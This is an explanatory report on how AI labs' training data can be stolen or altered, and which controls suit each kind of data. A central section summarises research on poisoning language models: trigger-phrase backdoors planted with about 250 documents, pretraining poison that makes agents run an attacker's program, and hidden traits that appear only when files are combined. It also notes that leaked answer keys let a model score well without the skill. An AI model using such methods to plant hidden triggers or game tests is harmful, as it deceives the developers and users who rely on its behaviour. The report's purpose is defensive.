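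Web text takes up the most space. In Dolma 3, an openly published training collection, 97 percent of the documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). Competitors can download the same archive, so a lab loses little if somebody copies its raw text. The cleaned version is worth more because it shows what the lab chose to keep. The privacy risk is small, although a lab's copy may include pages that their owners have since deleted.

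Labs license some works from publishers and other rights holders. OpenAI's copyright counsel cited the company's contract with news organisations such as the Associated Press, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The publisher and the lab each hold a copy, and few people at the lab need to open the files. A theft would hurt the publisher most, and might mean the lab had broken its contract.

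Datasets of human-written examples and ratings are small and expensive. Anthropic describes reviewers judging several answers to the same prompt for qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. Suppliers like Mercor may hold the finished examples, the lab's instructions and the workers' personal records. Per gigabyte, these files would probably help a competitor more than anything else on the list, though a competitor may also be able to buy similar data. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two rival suppliers criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's head denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

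User conversations are the most private kind of training data because they can contain medical questions, company documents and pasted passwords. Labs store them on the systems that run their chat services and copy some for training. If consumers agree to training, Anthropic keeps their chats for up to five years, according to a news report reposted by techyes, so one theft could expose years of a person's conversations.

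Test and grading material includes exam questions, answers and the programs that score a model. Research teams hold it, as do outside testers and sites such as Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents searched for solutions. Several labs may rely on the same tester. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that AI security incidents at all three companies involved one outside firm. A developer that has the answers can train a model to score well without the skill, so the test no longer measures that skill. Solutions to hacking tests are also dangerous because some are working attacks on real software.

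Synthetic data can stay inside the lab, but a thief would want it for training another model, just as imitators train on answers they collect from a model. One folder could hold many times the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic uses as its yardstick for distillation.

### Why a small part is enough

An egress limit is one of the best defences for weights, but it protects training data less well. Half of a set of graded examples is perhaps half as useful as the whole set, while half of a model's files are close to useless. Training data can also be much smaller than a model. If a lab limits outgoing traffic to 0.8 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days to copy out, but a million conversations of 10 kilobytes each (10 gigabytes in total) would take about 28 hours, and a 50-megabyte folder of grading instructions would take about eight minutes.

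Many more people also need to work with data than with weights. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reported that OpenAI's internal data platform served more than 3,500 employees and held over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. By May 2026 it had grown to about 4,000 users and 1.5 exabytes in 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*. OpenAI has not said that the platform holds its training sets, and much of the data is business data such as user counts, but people in research use it too. Anthropic asks for a colleague's approval when an employee wants access to weights, but a company could hardly do the same for every query on a platform with 4,000 users.

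### How each pattern would work

These ratings are rough estimates of how easily each pattern would expose each kind of data at a leading lab. They leave out synthetic data, which a lab can keep to itself.

| Kind of data | Server or cluster credential | Staff login | Public bucket or signed link | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Licensed works | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
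| Human-written examples and ratings | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| User conversations | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Test and grading material | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

A stolen server credential poses the greatest risk to user conversations. Capital One's firewall had no reason to read credit card applications, but a chat service has to read old conversations to show them to their owners. If the service's role can open everybody's chats, a thief who steals its credential can read them all, even if the permissions contain no mistake. The lab can reduce this risk by having a separate program release one user's chats at a time.

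Programs that collect web text are also exposed because they open strangers' files all day, as Hugging Face's preview workers did, and need outgoing internet connections. A lab can block those connections on the clusters that hold weights, but not on a crawler. An intruder who exploited a flaw in a crawler could therefore send out any data the crawler can read, so the lab has to keep its more sensitive data out of the crawler's reach.

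A thief with a staff login can read whatever that employee is allowed to read. Hardware keys and approved devices would stop most thieves who had only a password, but those who got through would find looser permissions on training data than on weights. OpenAI's data agent, an AI tool that finds and analyses tables for employees, works within each person's existing permissions. It also finds the right table, which Xu and colleagues call one of the most time-consuming parts of the work. An intruder using an employee's account might get the same help.

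Public buckets and signed links are a bigger risk for data than for weights because teams often export small pieces of data to test a program or show a partner a sample. DeepSeek's open database shows that conversations can also leak without anyone trying to share them. Licensed works are safer because few people have a reason to send them out.

Suppliers are the weakest point for three of the five kinds in the table. The lab's own cloud settings don't protect copies on a supplier's server, and the lab may not know how many copies the supplier has made. Poisoned software, which probably led to the theft from Mercor, can reach a small supplier more easily than a lab with a large security team.

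Companies that run models for others see users' conversations, and some have leaked them. Researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Each prompt contained fake AWS keys for an empty account, so when somebody tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked. At least three providers showed signs of a leak. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, dropped three of them and removed 125 services, run by those three and others, from its list of services that do not store prompts. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

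### Changing data instead of copying it

An intruder who can write to a lab's storage could poison the training data there, adding or changing examples so that a later model learns something its developer did not intend. The intruder might aim to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests will usually miss a backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

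In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that a small number of documents can be enough to poison a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Each poisoned document began normally, then had a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Larger models trained on more text, as they do in practice, so the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of it.

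The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and the models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of its training data. Researchers had previously generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

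Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of chosen examples. They trained an existing Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. This matters for human-written examples because a contractor could supply poisoned ones without breaking into anything.

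The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading labs' models. The experiments also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early survives the rest of a realistic training process. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Anthropic also argued that getting documents into the training set limits attackers more than the number of documents they need, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment posted on a random web page has about a 0.13 percent chance of ending up in training data, because most pages take no comments and filters remove most of the pages that do. An outsider would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in.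 An intruder who can write to the dataset after it has been filtered has to add only 250 files.

### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the 250-document experiment on a model as large as those of the leading labs, but two 2026 studies tested whether planted behaviour survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the web text, to make the agents run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path, and kept the later training clean.

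With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test requests, against 13.1 percent for the smallest. It did as well as an unpoisoned model on standard tests, so those would not have revealed the problem. With a rarer trigger, the rate was much lower even with that much poison, and it fell to 1.4 percent in a single run when the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents. Making an agent run a harmful program therefore seems to take far more than 250 documents, at least at this size.

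Graf and colleagues got a different result on model size when they planted a preference for one brand over another in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the largest kept under 15 percent. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger, which could explain the difference. Labs can't yet rely on a model's size to predict whether behavior planted by an intruder will survive fine-tuning.

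A lab that tests each supplier's file for poison separately could also pass one that causes trouble only when combined with other data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 5,000 lists of numbers from another model that had been told to answer in German. The requests for these lists all mentioned the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. The model trained on them alone never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added to the training data, it answered in German to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael.

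None of the thefts from AI companies is known to have changed training data, and nobody has reported that a stranger used Microsoft's writable link to replace files. Selling stolen data usually reveals the theft eventually, but a careful change to training data might go unnoticed until somebody used the trigger for the backdoor it created.

### Controls that suit data

Separate stores matter more for data than for weights because data varies so much in sensitivity. A program that cleans web pages should not be able to open user conversations. Labs should restrict write access as carefully as read access. Once a dataset is finished, no ordinary role needs to change it, so a lab can lock it and save any correction as a new version alongside the old one.

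Integrity checks can then show whether anybody has altered a file. The lab records a fingerprint of each file when it arrives and checks the file against it just before training. This catches an intruder's later changes, but not a file that was already bad on arrival. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main page, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to spot text that strangers have added. For purchased examples, the result from Clarke and colleagues is a reason to test a small model on the mixture as well as on each file, though a tester who does not know the trigger may still find nothing.

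Suppliers' access should expire automatically. In May 2026, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a master key. It removed the file but did not revoke the key, and in October an attacker used the key to get control of LiteLLM's code, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). A key that expired after 30 days would have been useless by then. A supplier's key to a shared bucket can likewise stay valid long after the project has ended.

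Making fewer copies is probably the most effective control. A lab can have contractors work inside its own systems, where each person sees one task at a time, and it can delete a supplier's copy when the job is done. It can remove names and passwords from conversations before anyone exports them, though Cursor's experience shows that this will miss a few. These steps slow the work and cost money, and some suppliers will want to keep using their own tools.

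When a copy of the data has to leave the lab, the lab can put a different set of fake keys in each copy, much as Dragos did with its prompts. If somebody tries a key, the lab learns that data has leaked and which supplier had that copy. A thief who never tries the keys won't trigger an alert.
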